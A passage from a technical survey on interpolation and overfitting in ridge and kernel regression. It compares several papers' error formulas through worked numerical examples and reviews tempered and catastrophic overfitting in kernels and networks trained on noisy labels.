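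Tsigler and Bartlett show that, for sub-Gaussian features, it is enough that the effective rank r_k is large compared with n and that no sample's tail part is much shorter than average. A positive ridge relaxes both conditions because it adds the same amount to every eigenvalue. A version of the result holds for features with heavier tails, as long as they have slightly more than four finite moments.

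The matching lower bounds still need stronger assumptions. The variance bound requires independent features. The bias bound requires that the signs of the coefficients be random and that reordering the standardised features leave their joint distribution unchanged. Without these assumptions, the error could be well below the upper bounds in special cases. Tsigler and Bartlett argue that such cases are rare, because even full independence does not allow a better variance bound.

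## Are the three analyses computing the same error?

At zero ridge, the formulas in Hastie et al. and Canatar et al. give exactly the same excess risk for every finite spectrum, target and noise level. Bartlett et al. have a simpler expression for the noise part of this risk, which agrees with the noise part of the other two formulas up to a constant factor. The papers differ much more in what they prove about the gap between the formula and the actual error.

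### Two formulas, one equation

Canatar and colleagues state their result in terms of κ, which solves

κ = nλ + Σ κs_i/(κ + ns_i).

The excess risk is then

[1/(1 − g)] · Σ s_i(κ²β_i² + σ²ns_i)/(κ + ns_i)², with g = Σ ns_i²/(κ + ns_i)².

(They write γ for g, which is unrelated to the ratio p/n.) Now put κ = nλ_*. Every κ + ns_i turns into n(s_i + λ_*), and dividing the first equation by λ_* gives

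n(1 − λ/λ_*) = Σ s_i/(s_i + λ_*).

The same substitution makes g equal to df₂/n. In the error, the powers of n cancel and leave the form used earlier for kernels:

excess risk = [Σ s_iλ_*²β_i²/(s_i + λ_*)² + (σ²/n) · df₂] / (1 − df₂/n).

The formula of Hastie and colleagues starts from a different unknown, c₀, which solves

1 − 1/γ = (1/p) · Σ 1/(1 + c₀γs_i).

If we set c₀γ = 1/λ_* and multiply both sides by p, the left side becomes p − n and the right side becomes Σ λ_*/(s_i + λ_*), which equals p − Σ s_i/(s_i + λ_*). Therefore Σ s_i/(s_i + λ_*) = n, which is the equation above with λ = 0.

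The variance takes one more step, because it contains the ratio of the two averages A and B. With the new symbol, A is λ_*²df₂/p and B is λ_*²/p times the sum of s_i/(s_i + λ_*)². To simplify B, write f_i for the learned fraction s_i/(s_i + λ_*). Then s_iλ_*/(s_i + λ_*)² is f_i(1 − f_i), and

Σ f_i(1 − f_i) = Σ f_i − Σ f_i² = n − df₂.

So B is exactly λ_*(n − df₂)/p, and γc₀A/B is exactly df₂/(n − df₂). Multiplying γc₀A/B by σ² gives the variance. The factor 1 + γc₀A/B in front of the bias is n/(n − df₂), which exactly equals the factor 1/(1 − df₂/n) in the kernel formula.

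| Quantity | Hastie and colleagues | Canatar and colleagues | Bartlett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective ridge λ_* | 1/(c₀γ) | κ/n | about T/n |
| df₂/n | γc₀A/(B + γc₀A) | g | about k*/n + n/R_{k*} |
| Magnification 1/(1 − df₂/n) | 1 + γc₀A/B | 1/(1 − g) | left out |

The sums are the more general of the two exact notations because they stay finite when there are infinitely many features. In that case, γ is infinite and an average over all eigenvalues is zero.

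Two groups published the same formula without remarking on it. *The Eigenlearning Framework* describes two research communities that "largely developed unaware of each other", one working on kernels with methods from physics and the other on linear regression with random matrices. The paper credits the first derivation to Peter Sollich, who obtained the formula for Gaussian processes in 2001.

### The equation as a budget

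The equation for λ_* is easiest to understand as dividing n units, one per sample, among the directions and the ridge. Direction i receives f_i units, which is always below 1, and a ridge λ receives nλ/λ_*. The effective ridge λ_* is the value at which these amounts sum to n.

An interpolator assigns all n units to the directions, by the conservation law described earlier. *The Eigenlearning Framework* illustrates this with ten points on a circle. It takes each of the ten eigenfunctions in turn as the target, fits a model to some of the points, and measures the overlap between the target and the fit. The ten overlaps always add up to the number of training points in kernel regression, and come close to it in wide neural networks.

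This constraint needs no assumption about the features, so it gives firm results where the error formula is only a conjecture. The parity function, for example, records whether an odd number of d yes-or-no inputs are "yes". A kernel is rotation-invariant if rotating all the inputs together leaves it unchanged. With such a kernel, when d is odd, parity has the smallest learned fraction among 2^(d−1) components. These fractions sum to at most n, so parity's is at most n/2^(d−1), and its normalised error is at least (1 − n/2^(d−1))². With 21 inputs and 100,000 samples, the error is at least about 0.82.

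Differentiating the budget equation at zero ridge also shows how much direction i gains from one more sample. The gain is f_i(1 − f_i)/(n − df₂), which is largest for a half-learned direction. Directions that the fit has barely begun to learn each gain little, but thousands of them together can account for nearly all of the one-unit total.

The sum of f_i(1 − f_i) is also the denominator in the magnification n/(n − df₂). Suppose the spectrum drops so sharply after the n-th eigenvalue that f_i is 1 for the first n directions and 0 for the rest. Every f_i(1 − f_i) is then zero, so the predicted error is infinite. This is the peak of double descent, which *The Eigenlearning Framework* describes as overconfidence that the target lies in the top n directions. Spreading the same total of n over more directions lowers the magnification.

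### Counting directions as learned or unlearned

The noise part of the formula depends on df₂, the sum of the squared fractions f_i². Bartlett and colleagues in effect replace each square with something simpler. A direction in the head counts as fully learned and adds 1. For a direction in the tail, s_i is small compared with λ_*, so f_i is close to s_i/λ_*. Replacing λ_* by the built-in ridge T/n, where T is the total variance of the tail, gives

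df₂ ≈ k* + Σ_{i>k*} s_i²/(T/n)² = k* + n²/R_{k*}.

Dividing by n gives k*/n + n/R_{k*}, the expression in their theorem.

There are two approximations, and both are easy to bound. Suppose first that the split falls exactly where s_i crosses λ_* and that the tail terms use the true λ_*. The count is then between df₂ and 4df₂, because s_i + λ_* is between one and two times the larger of s_i and λ_*.

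The other approximation is T/n for λ_*. In the budget, the tail receives at most T/λ_* units and at least T/(s_{k+1} + λ_*), and the k head directions receive at most k. If r_k is at least bn, it follows that

(1 − 1/b) · T/n ≤ λ_* ≤ (T/n)/(1 − k/n).

The built-in ridge is therefore accurate when b is large and k is small compared with n. But a large b also places directions with variances as low as about T/(bn) in the head. A direction near this threshold adds 1 to the count but only about 1/(1 + b)² to df₂.

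The bias works the same way. Tsigler and Bartlett compare their upper bound with the expression

Σ s_iβ_i² · (λ̃/(s_i + λ̃))², where λ̃ = λ + T/n,

which appears in their lower bound. It is the numerator of the exact bias, with λ̃ in place of λ_*. If k is the first index at which r_k exceeds bn, and the ridge is zero, the upper bound exceeds this expression by a factor of at most (1 + b)² or (1 + 1/b)², whichever is larger. At b = 1 the factor is 4. For the variance, the corresponding factor is at most 9. These factors concern only the gap between two formulas. Further constants, which depend on the distribution of the features, separate both formulas from the actual error, and nobody has computed those.

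They also rewrite the variance bound as a sum of s_i²/(s_i² + λ̃²), divided by n, which is even closer to df₂/n. Since (s_i + λ̃)² lies between s_i² + λ̃² and twice that, each term is between one and two times s_i²/(s_i + λ̃)², the corresponding term of df₂ at the same effective ridge.

### One example through all three

Suppose there are 100 samples, ten directions of variance 1 and 10,000 directions of variance 0.001. The target has norm 1 and lies in the ten high-variance directions, the noise variance is 1, and there is no ridge penalty. Always predicting zero would give an excess risk of 1.

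Ten strong directions and a weak tail with a total variance of 10 give the budget equation

10/(1 + λ_*) + 10/(0.001 + λ_*) = 100,

and its solution is λ_* ≈ 0.109. Each strong direction has a learned fraction of 0.902 and each weak one a learned fraction of 0.0091. Together the strong directions use 9 of the 100 units, and the weak ones use 91. Of the next sample's unit, 99% would again go to weak directions, which contain no signal.

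The squares of the fractions add up to 8.13 in the strong directions and 0.83 in the weak ones, so df₂ is 8.96. Noise therefore contributes 8.96/91.04 = 0.098 to the excess risk. The fit misses a fraction 0.0982 of each strong coefficient, and the bias is 0.0982²/0.9104 = 0.0106. The two terms add up to an excess risk of 0.109, which matches λ_* only by coincidence.

Solving the formulas of Hastie et al. for c₀ at γ = 100.1 gives 0.0917, and those of Canatar et al. give κ = 10.89. Both sets of formulas lead to the same values, 0.098 and 0.0106.

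In Bartlett et al.'s analysis, r_k is at most 20 up to k = 9 and jumps to 10,000 at k = 10. The split index k* is therefore 10 for any b up to 100, and R₁₀ is 10,000. The noise expression is 10/100 + 100/10,000 = 0.11. This effectively uses 11 for df₂ instead of 8.96, but it also omits the magnification of 1.10, so the two errors partly cancel.

| | Noise | Signal |
|---|---|---|
| Exact formula | 0.098 | 0.0106 |
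| Bartlett and colleagues, before constants | 0.11 | 0.45 |
| Tsigler and Bartlett, before constants | 0.11 | 0.01 |

The 0.45 is √(r₀/n) with r₀ = 20. It is about 40 times too large, because the 2019 bound ignores where the target lies.

Varying the number of samples while keeping the spectrum fixed shows how reliable the count is. In the last column, k* is fixed at 10 throughout.

| n | λ_* | T/n | Noise cost, exact formula | k*/n + n/R_{k*} |
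|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.109 | 0.100 | 0.098 | 0.110 |
| 316 | 0.0316 | 0.0316 | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| 1,000 | 0.0091 | 0.0100 | 0.121 | 0.110 |
| 5,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0020 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 9,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0011 | 8.9 | 0.90 |

Up to 1,000 samples, the count stays within about 12% of the formula. Near n = p, it misses the double-descent peak altogether, because it lacks the magnification and because T/n is ten times too large. Missing the peak does not contradict the theorem. At n = 9,000, r₁₀ is only 1.1 times n, so the split index does not exist for any b above 1.1. The theorem then gives only a lower bound, a fixed multiple of σ², and 8.9 is compatible with that bound.

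### What each group proved

In this example, none of the three papers provides a useful guarantee that a formula is accurate, though a formula can be accurate without one.

The error bound in Hastie et al., C/n^(1/7), is C/1.93 here. C depends on p/n, which is 100 here, and on the inverse of the smallest eigenvalue, which is 1,000, but the theorem does not specify how. Even if C were 1, the bound would need 10¹⁴ samples to guarantee the error due to noise to within 0.01.

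If k*, here n/10, is below n/c₁ for an unknown constant c₁, the theorem in Bartlett et al. gives the error due to noise as 0.11, up to a constant factor. Otherwise, it gives only a lower bound. Canatar et al. have no theorem about the error.

| Analysis | Guarantee | Samples and features | Type of features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hastie and colleagues | Additive error of at most C/n^(1/7), with C unknown | p/n bounded and not close to 1; eigenvalues bounded above and away from zero | Linear mixtures of independent quantities with bounded moments |
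| Canatar and colleagues | No proof | Any n, finitely or infinitely many features | Any kernel, but the derivation treats its features as Gaussian |
| Bartlett and colleagues | Noise cost from above and below, up to unknown constant factors; a loose upper bound for the signal | Any n and p, including infinite p, with k* below n/c₁ | Linear mixtures of independent sub-Gaussian quantities |
| Tsigler and Bartlett | Upper bounds for noise and signal, up to unknown constant factors; matching lower bounds under stronger assumptions | Any n and p, if the tail acts like a ridge | Sub-Gaussian; the upper bounds allow dependence |
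| Cheng and Montanari | Relative error that shrinks as n grows | Any n and p, including infinite p, under conditions on the spectrum | Linear mixtures of independent sub-Gaussian quantities, and some dependent ones |

The entries in the last column differ less than they seem to. *The Eigenlearning Framework* points out that the kernel papers approximate the features as random and structureless, while the regression papers assume much the same thing. Later proofs cover kernels with dependent features, but only in particular cases.

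### A proof of the common formula

Cheng and Montanari wanted a theorem that does not require choosing a limit in advance. A statistician with 1,000 samples and 50 features cannot tell whether to treat the number of features as fixed, as a fixed fraction of n, or as something in between, and classical theory treats these as separate problems. Their theorem bounds the relative error of the common formula for a given n, spectrum and ridge.

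Montanari (2023), in *Overparametrization in machine learning*, states the result by means of a simpler problem, the equivalent sequence model. Instead of n samples that mix all the directions, one receives a single noisy measurement of each direction:

u_i = √s_i · β_i + (ω/√n) · g_i,

where the g_i are independent standard Gaussian numbers. The estimate of β_i is √s_i · u_i/(s_i + λ_*), which is ridge regression on that one measurement. The noise level ω² is σ² plus the excess risk of these estimates.

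The whole formula follows in two lines. Shrinkage costs B = Σ s_iβ_i²(λ_*/(s_i + λ_*))², and the measurement noise costs ω² · df₂/n. Writing E for the excess risk and σ² + E for ω² gives

E = B + (σ² + E) · df₂/n,

and solving for E gives the common formula. In the example, B is 0.0096 and ω² is 1.109, so E is 0.0096 + 1.109 × 0.0896 = 0.109. This also explains the magnification. Errors in the other directions disturb the estimate of each coefficient in the same way as label noise does, and they in turn depend on the noise.

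The equivalence is reliable for the total error but not for every coefficient. In the sequence model, the scatter of direction i is ω²f_i²/n, whatever β_i is. *The Eigenlearning Framework* gives the same expression for kernels. It notes that Jacot and colleagues (2020) found an extra term that depends on β_i, but argues against this term because the variances add up to the right total without it.

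But the extra term is too small to show in the total, so that check cannot settle the question. We can settle it with isotropic Gaussian features, using n = 100, p = 200, no noise, and a β of length 1 along one axis. The fitted coefficient on that axis is a diagonal entry of a random projection. Its variance is known exactly and equals 0.0025, twice the 0.00125 that the shorter expression gives. Jacot and colleagues are therefore right about that coefficient, but the total hardly changes because the other 199 coefficients each have a variance of 0.00124, close to the shorter expression's value.

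### What the theorem needs

The proof moves from the fixed formula to the random error by adding one sample at a time. It relies on the Hanson-Wright inequality, which keeps xᵀMx close to its average for a new sample x and a fixed matrix M. Bordelon and colleagues needed the same property when they averaged a numerator and a denominator separately in their sample-by-sample derivation for kernels. They took that step as a shortcut, but it can be proved under the assumptions of Cheng and Montanari. Independent sub-Gaussian quantities meet those assumptions, as do some dependent ones, such as those with a strongly log-concave density (a single-peaked density that falls off at least as fast as a Gaussian).

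The theorem depends on the spectrum through an effective dimension D, the largest of n and r₀, r₁, …, r_{n−1}. It is strongest when the explicit ridge λ is a fixed fraction of λ_*, not close to 0 or 1. In that case, if the eigenvalues fall as a power of i, the relative error vanishes as long as D grows no faster than about n^1.32 for the variance and n^1.16 for the bias. The bias result also needs Σ β_i²/s_i to stay bounded, a condition the paper treats as a by-product of the proof.

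In the proportional setting of Hastie and colleagues, with a positive ridge, the relative error is close to 1/n for the variance and 1/√n for the bias. They expected 1/√n for both. The error is smaller for the variance because the eigenvalues of a random covariance matrix do not fluctuate independently, and their deviations largely cancel in a sum over all of them.

### Removing the ridge

The bounds for a positive ridge fail at λ = 0, so Cheng and Montanari, like Hastie and colleagues, approximate the interpolator by a ridge fit with a small λ. The resulting rate is again slow: in the proportional setting, the relative error is at most of order n^(−1/14) for the variance and n^(−1/28) for the bias. The bias factor falls to 0.1 only at 10²⁸ samples. Cheng and Montanari do not believe these exponents are the true ones.

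The argument also requires the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of the sample covariance not to be too small compared with λ_*, since otherwise even a tiny ridge would change the fit. A further difficulty is that the bound for the bias contains a leftover term that does not shrink in proportion to the bias.

That term becomes a problem for the spectra closest to those of common kernels. Cheng and Montanari call a spectrum polynomially varying if multiplying the index by a fixed factor changes the eigenvalue by at most a bounded factor. Power laws and some staircases qualify, but exponential decay does not. For an interpolator with such a spectrum, they prove that the variance follows the formula with a relative error of order n^(−1/15). This requires λ_*/s_n and D/n to grow no faster than a power of log n, which holds for power laws. They prove nothing comparable for the bias, because the leftover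 term is larger than their upper bound on the bias. The formula for the interpolator's full excess risk therefore remains unproven in this setting, even for Gaussian features.

Their simulations suggest that the gap is in the proof, not the formula. They drew Gaussian features with eigenvalues i^(−α), gave the target equal coefficients in the top 100 directions, and fitted interpolators to up to n = 500 samples. In Montanari's plots, α is 1.3, 1.5 or 2. The median bias and variance over 20 trials followed the formula closely, and the remaining discrepancy looked multiplicative. For these spectra, the bias falls towards zero as n grows, while the variance levels off at a positive value.

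### A sharper account of benign overfitting

For the benign infinite spectrum of Bartlett and colleagues, with eigenvalues close to 1/(i · (ln i)^q) and q > 1, the formula supplies the constant that their noise cost of order 1/ln n lacks. The effective ridge is about s_n · ln n/(q − 1), and the sum of squared fractions gives

variance ≈ σ² · (q − 1)/ln n.

The spectrum is polynomially varying, so the variance result for interpolators applies. The expression k*/n + n/R_{k*} is approximately (b + 1/b)(q − 1)/ln n, which is about twice the true value at b = 1 and ten times at b = 10. With q = 2 and a million samples, the leading term of the true variance is about 7% of σ².

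Cheng and Montanari also derive a general bound in the style of Bartlett and colleagues, with explicit constants. They split the spectrum at λ_* itself. If k is the number of eigenvalues that are at least λ_*, the variance in the formula is at most

σ² · (k + Σ_{i>k} s_i²/s_{k+1}²) / (n − df₂).

This is convenient when the eigenvalues fall gradually, but it fails badly when there is a gap at the split. In the worked example it gives 110, while the formula gives 0.098. Montanari's slides show where the bound becomes loose. The second-to-last line has λ_*² in place of s_{k+1}² and gives a bound of 0.119. In the example, λ_* is 0.109 and s_{k+1} is 0.001, so replacing λ_*² with s_{k+1}² multiplies the tail sum by about 12,000.

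The theorem for interpolators does not cover the worked example either. One of its conditions contains an unspecified constant, which would have to exceed a trillion for the condition to hold at n = 100. The constant would have to be this large because the sample is small, not because of the spectrum's shape. When the tail is flat, s_{k+1} · D equals T, and T is about nλ_*. The condition requires the ratio of s_{k+1} · D to nλ_* to be small compared with a power of n, and this ratio stays near 1 however many weak directions there are. For large enough n, the theorem does establish the variance formula for two-level spectra of this kind, including benign ones.

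## How much does fitting the noise cost when it is neither harmless nor ruinous?

Many common kernels have eigenvalues that fall as a power of their index, s_i = i^(−α) with α above 1. For this spectrum, the theorem of Bartlett et al. guarantees only that fitting the noise always adds at least some unknown multiple of σ² to the error. It gives no upper bound unless α is very close to 1, so the lasting increase could be 1% or 100% of σ², or it could grow without limit. The error formula shared by Hastie et al. and Canatar et al. gives the actual figure.

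### The power-law calculation

With no ridge, the learned fraction of direction i is f_i = 1/(1 + λ_*i^α), and these fractions must add up to n. For large n, the sum is close to an integral. Writing t for λ_*^(1/α) · i gives

n ≈ λ_*^(−1/α) · ∫₀^∞ dt/(1 + t^α).

The sum of squares df₂ has the same form with (1 + t^α)² in the denominator. Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, evaluate both integrals and find that the complicated factors cancel, which they take as a hint that a shorter route exists. Integration by parts provides one:

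∫₀^∞ dt/(1 + t^α) = α · ∫₀^∞ t^α/(1 + t^α)² dt.

The integrand on the left is f, and the one on the right is f(1 − f). Since the fractions f_i add up to n and the products f_i(1 − f_i) add up to n − df₂, this means n = α(n − df₂). Therefore

df₂/n = 1 − 1/α

excess risk from noise = σ² · df₂/(n − df₂) = (α − 1)σ².

As n grows, fitting the noise adds 0.5σ² to the excess risk at α = 1.5 and σ² at α = 2. The latter doubles the total error on a new noisy response. With α = 2, the added risk is already 0.99σ² at 100 samples. The bias disappears as n grows, because λ_* shrinks to zero and the fit eventually learns every direction with a positive eigenvalue, so the whole excess risk tends to (α − 1)σ².

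The same calculation works for other spectra. Differentiating the budget equation shows that if λ_* falls as n^(−a) near a given sample size, the magnification n/(n − df₂) equals a, so fitting the noise adds (a − 1)σ² to the test error. For a power law, a equals α, and this added error approaches zero as α approaches 1. The benign spectra of Bartlett et al. are close to this limit, since their λ_* falls only slightly faster than 1/n.

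With exponential decay, s_i = e^(−i), each new sample divides λ_* by about e, so the exponent a is about n. Only a few directions are partly learned at any n, and n − df₂ stays close to 1. Fitting the noise then adds about (n − 1)σ² to the expected test error, which is 99σ² with 100 samples and grows with more data.

### Three kinds of overfitting

Mallinar and colleagues add two categories to benign overfitting. Overfitting is tempered if the total error tends to a finite value above σ², and catastrophic if it tends to infinity. For classification into K classes, catastrophic means an error rate of 1 − 1/K, the rate of random guessing. Their theorem sorts kernel regressions as follows:

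| Ridge | Eigenvalues | Limit of total error | Overfitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| nλ fixed above zero | Any with a finite sum | σ² | Benign |
| None | 1/(i · (ln i)^q), q > 1 | σ² | Benign |
| None | i^(−α), α > 1 | ασ² | Tempered |
| None | Falling at least as fast as i^(−ln i) | Infinite | Catastrophic |

The theorem requires infinitely many positive eigenvalues and a target with no power in directions whose eigenvalue is zero. In the first row, λ shrinks as 1/n, because a constant λ would keep shrinking the signal and leave a bias that more data would not remove. Even this weak ridge makes a power-law spectrum benign, because it stops λ_* from falling faster than 1/n. With α = 2, nλ = 1 and 10,000 samples, df₂ is about 77, and the noise adds 0.8% of σ² to the test error instead of 100%.

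For inputs spread over d dimensions, the eigenvalues of the Laplace kernel fall roughly as i^(−(d+1)/d). The exponent α is then 1 + 1/d, and the predicted extra error from fitting the noise is σ²/d, which is σ² in one dimension and 0.1σ² in ten. On a sphere, the eigenvalues of the neural tangent kernel for networks with the ReLU activation, max(0, t), decay at the same rate. The Gaussian kernel's eigenvalues fall faster than any power in a fixed dimension, so its overfitting is catastrophic.

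Nearest-neighbour prediction illustrates the tempered case. It copies the response of the closest training point, including its noise, so the excess squared error tends to σ², as for a power law with α = 2. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) distinguishes between storing noisy labels and expressing them in predictions at new points. In its example, the nearest-neighbour classifier has an excess risk of about 0.12. A second classifier, which returns the memorised label at each training input but takes a majority vote elsewhere, stores as much noise but has an excess risk of 0.001.

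Mallinar and colleagues tested their predictions on points drawn uniformly from a sphere, with pure noise of variance 1 as the training labels, so the correct prediction was zero everywhere. With a ridge of nλ = 0.1, the Gaussian kernel's error approached zero. Without a ridge, the Laplace kernel's error levelled off and the Gaussian kernel's error eventually grew. In another test, with 10,000 Gaussian features and exact power-law variances, the total error at n = 1,024 was close to ασ² across a range of α. For the real Laplace kernel, the excess error fell roughly in proportion to 1/d, but the experiment could not establish whether the constant of proportionality was exactly 1.

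### Networks trained on noisy labels

In the same 2022 paper, Mallinar and colleagues looked for tempered overfitting in deep networks. They trained a Wide ResNet, a large convolutional network, to tell animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10 images after flipping up to half of the training labels, then measured its error on correctly labelled test images. With more training images, the curves of test error against label noise converged to a limit well above zero.

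A much easier task gave the same result. A fully connected network with three layers of 1,024 units had to learn that every point on a sphere in ten dimensions has the label 1. When some labels were flipped and the network was trained to fit them all, it failed to learn this constant function, even with 360,000 training points. Across the classification experiments, the limiting test error rose by about one percentage point for each additional 1% of flipped labels. Nearest-neighbour classification behaves in the same way.

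Mallinar and colleagues trained networks to tell zeros from ones in photographs of house numbers. When they stopped training early, at a time chosen by cross-validation, the test error approached zero as n grew, even with many wrong labels. It did not approach zero when they trained the same networks until they fitted every label. In a regression task with noise of variance 1, a smaller network came close to the best possible error early in training. It got worse once its training error had dropped below the noise level, by which point it must have started to fit noise.

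These experiments extrapolate to infinite n from datasets of moderate size, and no theorem covers the networks in them. Proofs exist only for much simpler networks. According to the survey in *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026), when two-layer networks are trained on a constant target with flipped labels, overfitting is benign if the input dimension exceeds roughly n² log n, but only tempered in one dimension. For another kind of two-layer network with a single input, overfitting is tempered in absolute error but catastrophic in squared error, so the classification depends on the measure of error as well as the model. *Deep lifts* (2026) proves an upper bound for wider interpolating networks in which one term stays proportional to the share of corrupted labels, however large n is. This bound is consistent with tempered overfitting but does not rule out benign overfitting.

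A later experiment casts doubt on the harm done by the last stage of training. In *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) trained networks on 2,800 images of cats and 2,800 of dogs with correct labels, plus 1,400 images of cars labelled "cat" or "dog" at random. The networks had about 1, 10 or 100 times as many parameters as there were images. They tested each network on 2,000 new images of cats and dogs and averaged the results over about 30 runs.

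The shallow networks and those with fixed random features got worse as they fitted the random labels, but the larger deep networks did not. The larger deep networks reached their lowest test error after they had fitted every randomly labelled car, and early stopping brought no visible gain. The pattern held when the random labels were on cats and dogs instead of cars, and when the share of random labels rose to 80%.

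This does not refute tempered overfitting. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová used at most 9,216 training images, and they compared each network with earlier stages of itself, not with the best possible predictor. The test error still settled at very different levels depending on the amount of data and label noise. In the squared-error runs, the training loss stayed above zero, so these networks classified the noisy labels correctly without fitting them exactly. The results do conflict with those on house numbers about the value of early stopping. The datasets, the kind of noise and the training procedures all differed, and neither paper isolates the cause of the conflict.

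Boncoraglio and Zdeborová show that a kernel can behave like their deep networks. On a high-dimensional sphere with n proportional to the dimension, if the built-in ridge from the kernel's nonlinear part is strong enough for the share of random labels, the test error keeps falling until the kernel interpolates the data. They leave open how a network might learn features with this property.

### The cost of overfitting

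An interpolator can have a large error because it fits noise, or because the target is hard for any model with the same features. In *An Agnostic View on the Cost of Overfitting in (Kernel) Ridge Regression*, Zhou, Vardi and colleagues (2023) separate these causes by defining the cost of overfitting as the interpolator's total error divided by the total error of ridge regression with the best possible λ. A ratio of 1.1 means that fitting the data exactly, instead of tuning the ridge, raised the error by 10%.

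The ratio is never larger than the magnification n/(n − df₂) at zero ridge, whatever the target. The proof uses the formula in the form

total error = (B + σ²)/(1 − df₂/n),

where B is the squared error of the average predictor. For any ridge, the total error is at least B + σ², because the denominator is at most 1. Reducing the ridge to zero can only reduce B. So the best ridge has a total error of at least B + σ² with B taken at zero ridge, and the interpolator's error is exactly that amount times its magnification.

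No bound that ignores the target can be tighter, because when the target is zero, an infinite ridge predicts it perfectly and the ratio equals the magnification. The ratio also approaches the magnification as n grows whenever the best ridge regression's error approaches σ². For a fixed power law, the cost of overfitting therefore tends to α.

The worked example of the previous section, with 100 samples, ten directions of variance 1 and 10,000 of variance 0.001, has a magnification of 1.098. If the target lies entirely in the weak directions, with its power and the noise variance both still 1, the interpolator's excess risk is about 1.18. Most of this comes from the target being too hard to learn rather than from overfitting. Even the best ridge regression can do no better than predict almost zero everywhere, which gives a total error of 2.00, and the interpolator's total error of 2.18 is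 only 9% higher.

Zhou and colleagues then bound the magnification with the effective ranks of Bartlett and colleagues. For any k below n,

magnification ≤ 1 / [(1 − k/n)² · (1 − n/R_k)]

magnification ≤ 1 / [(1 − k/n) · (1 − n/(k + r_k))],

provided that R_k, or k + r_k respectively, is larger than n. The familiar quantities k/n and n/R_k reappear, this time without unknown constants. In the example, k = 10 gives upper bounds of 1.25 and 1.12.

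There is also a lower bound. For any b > 0, let k be the first index at which k + b·r_k reaches n. Every direction up to the k-th then has a learned fraction above b/(b + 1), so df₂/n is at least (b/(b + 1))² · k/n. In the example, a value of b just below 5 gives a magnification of at least 1.07. The true value of 1.098 therefore lies between two limits that can be calculated by hand from the spectrum. These limits apply only to the formula and don't bound how far a particular dataset's error differs from it.

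For a fixed infinite spectrum, Zhou and colleagues show that overfitting is benign if k/r_k tends to zero as k grows, tempered if it tends to a positive number, and catastrophic if it tends to infinity. This test settles a question Mallinar and colleagues had left open about spectra that decay at rates between those in their theorem. For a power law, k/r_k tends to α − 1, which is exactly the excess error from fitting the noise, in units of σ². The general upper bound behind the test is looser: at α = 1.5 it gives a magnification of about 4.4 at best, while the true one is 1.5.

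### The Gaussian kernel

The finding that the Gaussian kernel overfits catastrophically assumes a fixed width, but in practice people choose a narrower kernel when they have more data. In *Overfitting Behaviour of Gaussian Kernel Ridgeless Regression*, Medvedev, Vardi and Srebro (2024) ask whether this prevents catastrophic overfitting. They take n inputs spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, where neighbouring samples are typically about n^(−1/(d−1)) apart, and let the width vary with n in any way.

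| Kernel width compared with the spacing | Total error as n grows |
|---|---|
| Much narrower | Stays finite, but no better than always predicting zero |
| Comparable | Stays finite and above σ²; worse than predicting zero if the noise is strong enough |
| Much wider | Tends to infinity |

A very narrow kernel puts a spike at each training point and predicts almost zero elsewhere, so the noise barely affects its predictions there, but it also learns nothing. This counts as tempered overfitting, as does always predicting zero, so a tempered predictor isn't necessarily useful. No choice of width brings the error down to σ². Medvedev and colleagues leave open whether a width comparable to the spacing between training points can beat predicting zero when the noise is weak.

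For the Laplace kernel in one dimension, *On the Inconsistency of Kernel Ridgeless Regression in Fixed Dimensions* (2022) likewise finds no width that recovers the target. Changing the kernel itself does help. Mallinar and colleagues describe one such change, which adds a constant to K(x, x′) only when x = x′. The fit then passes through every training label but equals ordinary ridge regression everywhere else, so its overfitting is benign.

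The dimension matters because it sets how many harmonics of each degree share an eigenvalue. The Gaussian kernel's eigenvalues drop steeply from one high degree to the next, so at a given n the partly learned directions belong mostly to one or two degrees. On a sphere in three dimensions, 10,000 samples reach about degree 100, and that degree contains only 2% of the directions up to and including it. With so few partly learned directions, the magnification is large and keeps growing with n.

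In high dimensions, the far more numerous harmonics of the next degree provide the built-in ridge described earlier. Mallinar and colleagues saw no catastrophic growth on a sphere in 1,001 dimensions with up to a million samples. That sphere has 501,500 harmonics of degree 2 and over 160 million of degree 3, so a million samples are enough to learn little beyond the quadratic part of a target.

If n and d grow together, overfitting can be benign even with a fixed width. For example, when n grows as d^1.5, it lies between the number of linear harmonics and the number of quadratic ones. With k covering the constant and linear functions, the second bound of Zhou and colleagues then shows that the cost of overfitting is at most 1.38 at d = 100 and n = 1,000, and at most 1.03 at d = 10,000 and n = 1,000,000. More generally, when n grows as a power of d, overfitting is benign if the exponent is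 not a whole number and tempered if it is. At a whole-number exponent, n stays comparable to the number of harmonics of one degree, and a fixed share of them remains only partly learned. For the excess risk to vanish as well, the target must be a polynomial of low enough degree to be learned from n samples.

Medvedev and colleagues also consider cases where the dimension d grows more slowly than any power of n. If d grows as log n, a broad class of kernels, including the Gaussian, cannot overfit benignly. The Gaussian kernel can overfit benignly when d grows as exp(√log n), for polynomial targets of any degree. Convergence is extremely slow. Their bound contains a term of order 1/log n, and their examples go from 16 dimensions with 65,536 samples to 256 dimensions with about 1.8 × 10¹⁹.

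### What these results assume

Mallinar, Zhou, Medvedev and their colleagues all treat the common error formula as exact. They justify this by Gaussian universality, the hypothesis that the error would stay the same if Gaussian features with the same covariance replaced the real ones. The experiments with real kernels on spheres test this hypothesis, and they showed the predicted kind of overfitting. The power-law experiment, which closely matched ασ², cannot test it because its features were already Gaussian. Cheng, Lucchi and colleagues (2024) later proved tempered and catastrophic overfitting for sub-Gaussian features in *Characterizing Overfitting in Kernel Ridgeless Regression Through the Eigenspectrum*.

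The spectrum alone may not predict the error from fitting noise with a neural tangent kernel. *A Comprehensive Analysis on the Learning Curve in Kernel Ridge Regression* (2024) fitted noise without a ridge at points drawn from a two-dimensional disk. The Laplace kernel's error levelled off as predicted, but the error of a ReLU neural tangent kernel kept growing, although its eigenvalues also follow a power law. Mallinar and colleagues had predicted tempered overfitting for this kernel on a sphere, so the result on the disk does not directly contradict them. Medvedev and colleagues nevertheless caution that the formula may fail for neural tangent kernels in a fixed dimension.

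## When do more parameters, more data or less regularisation lower the error?

Adding features or samples can raise the error as the model approaches the double-descent peak. A suitable ridge penalty removes the peak in both cases.

### One curve, read in two directions

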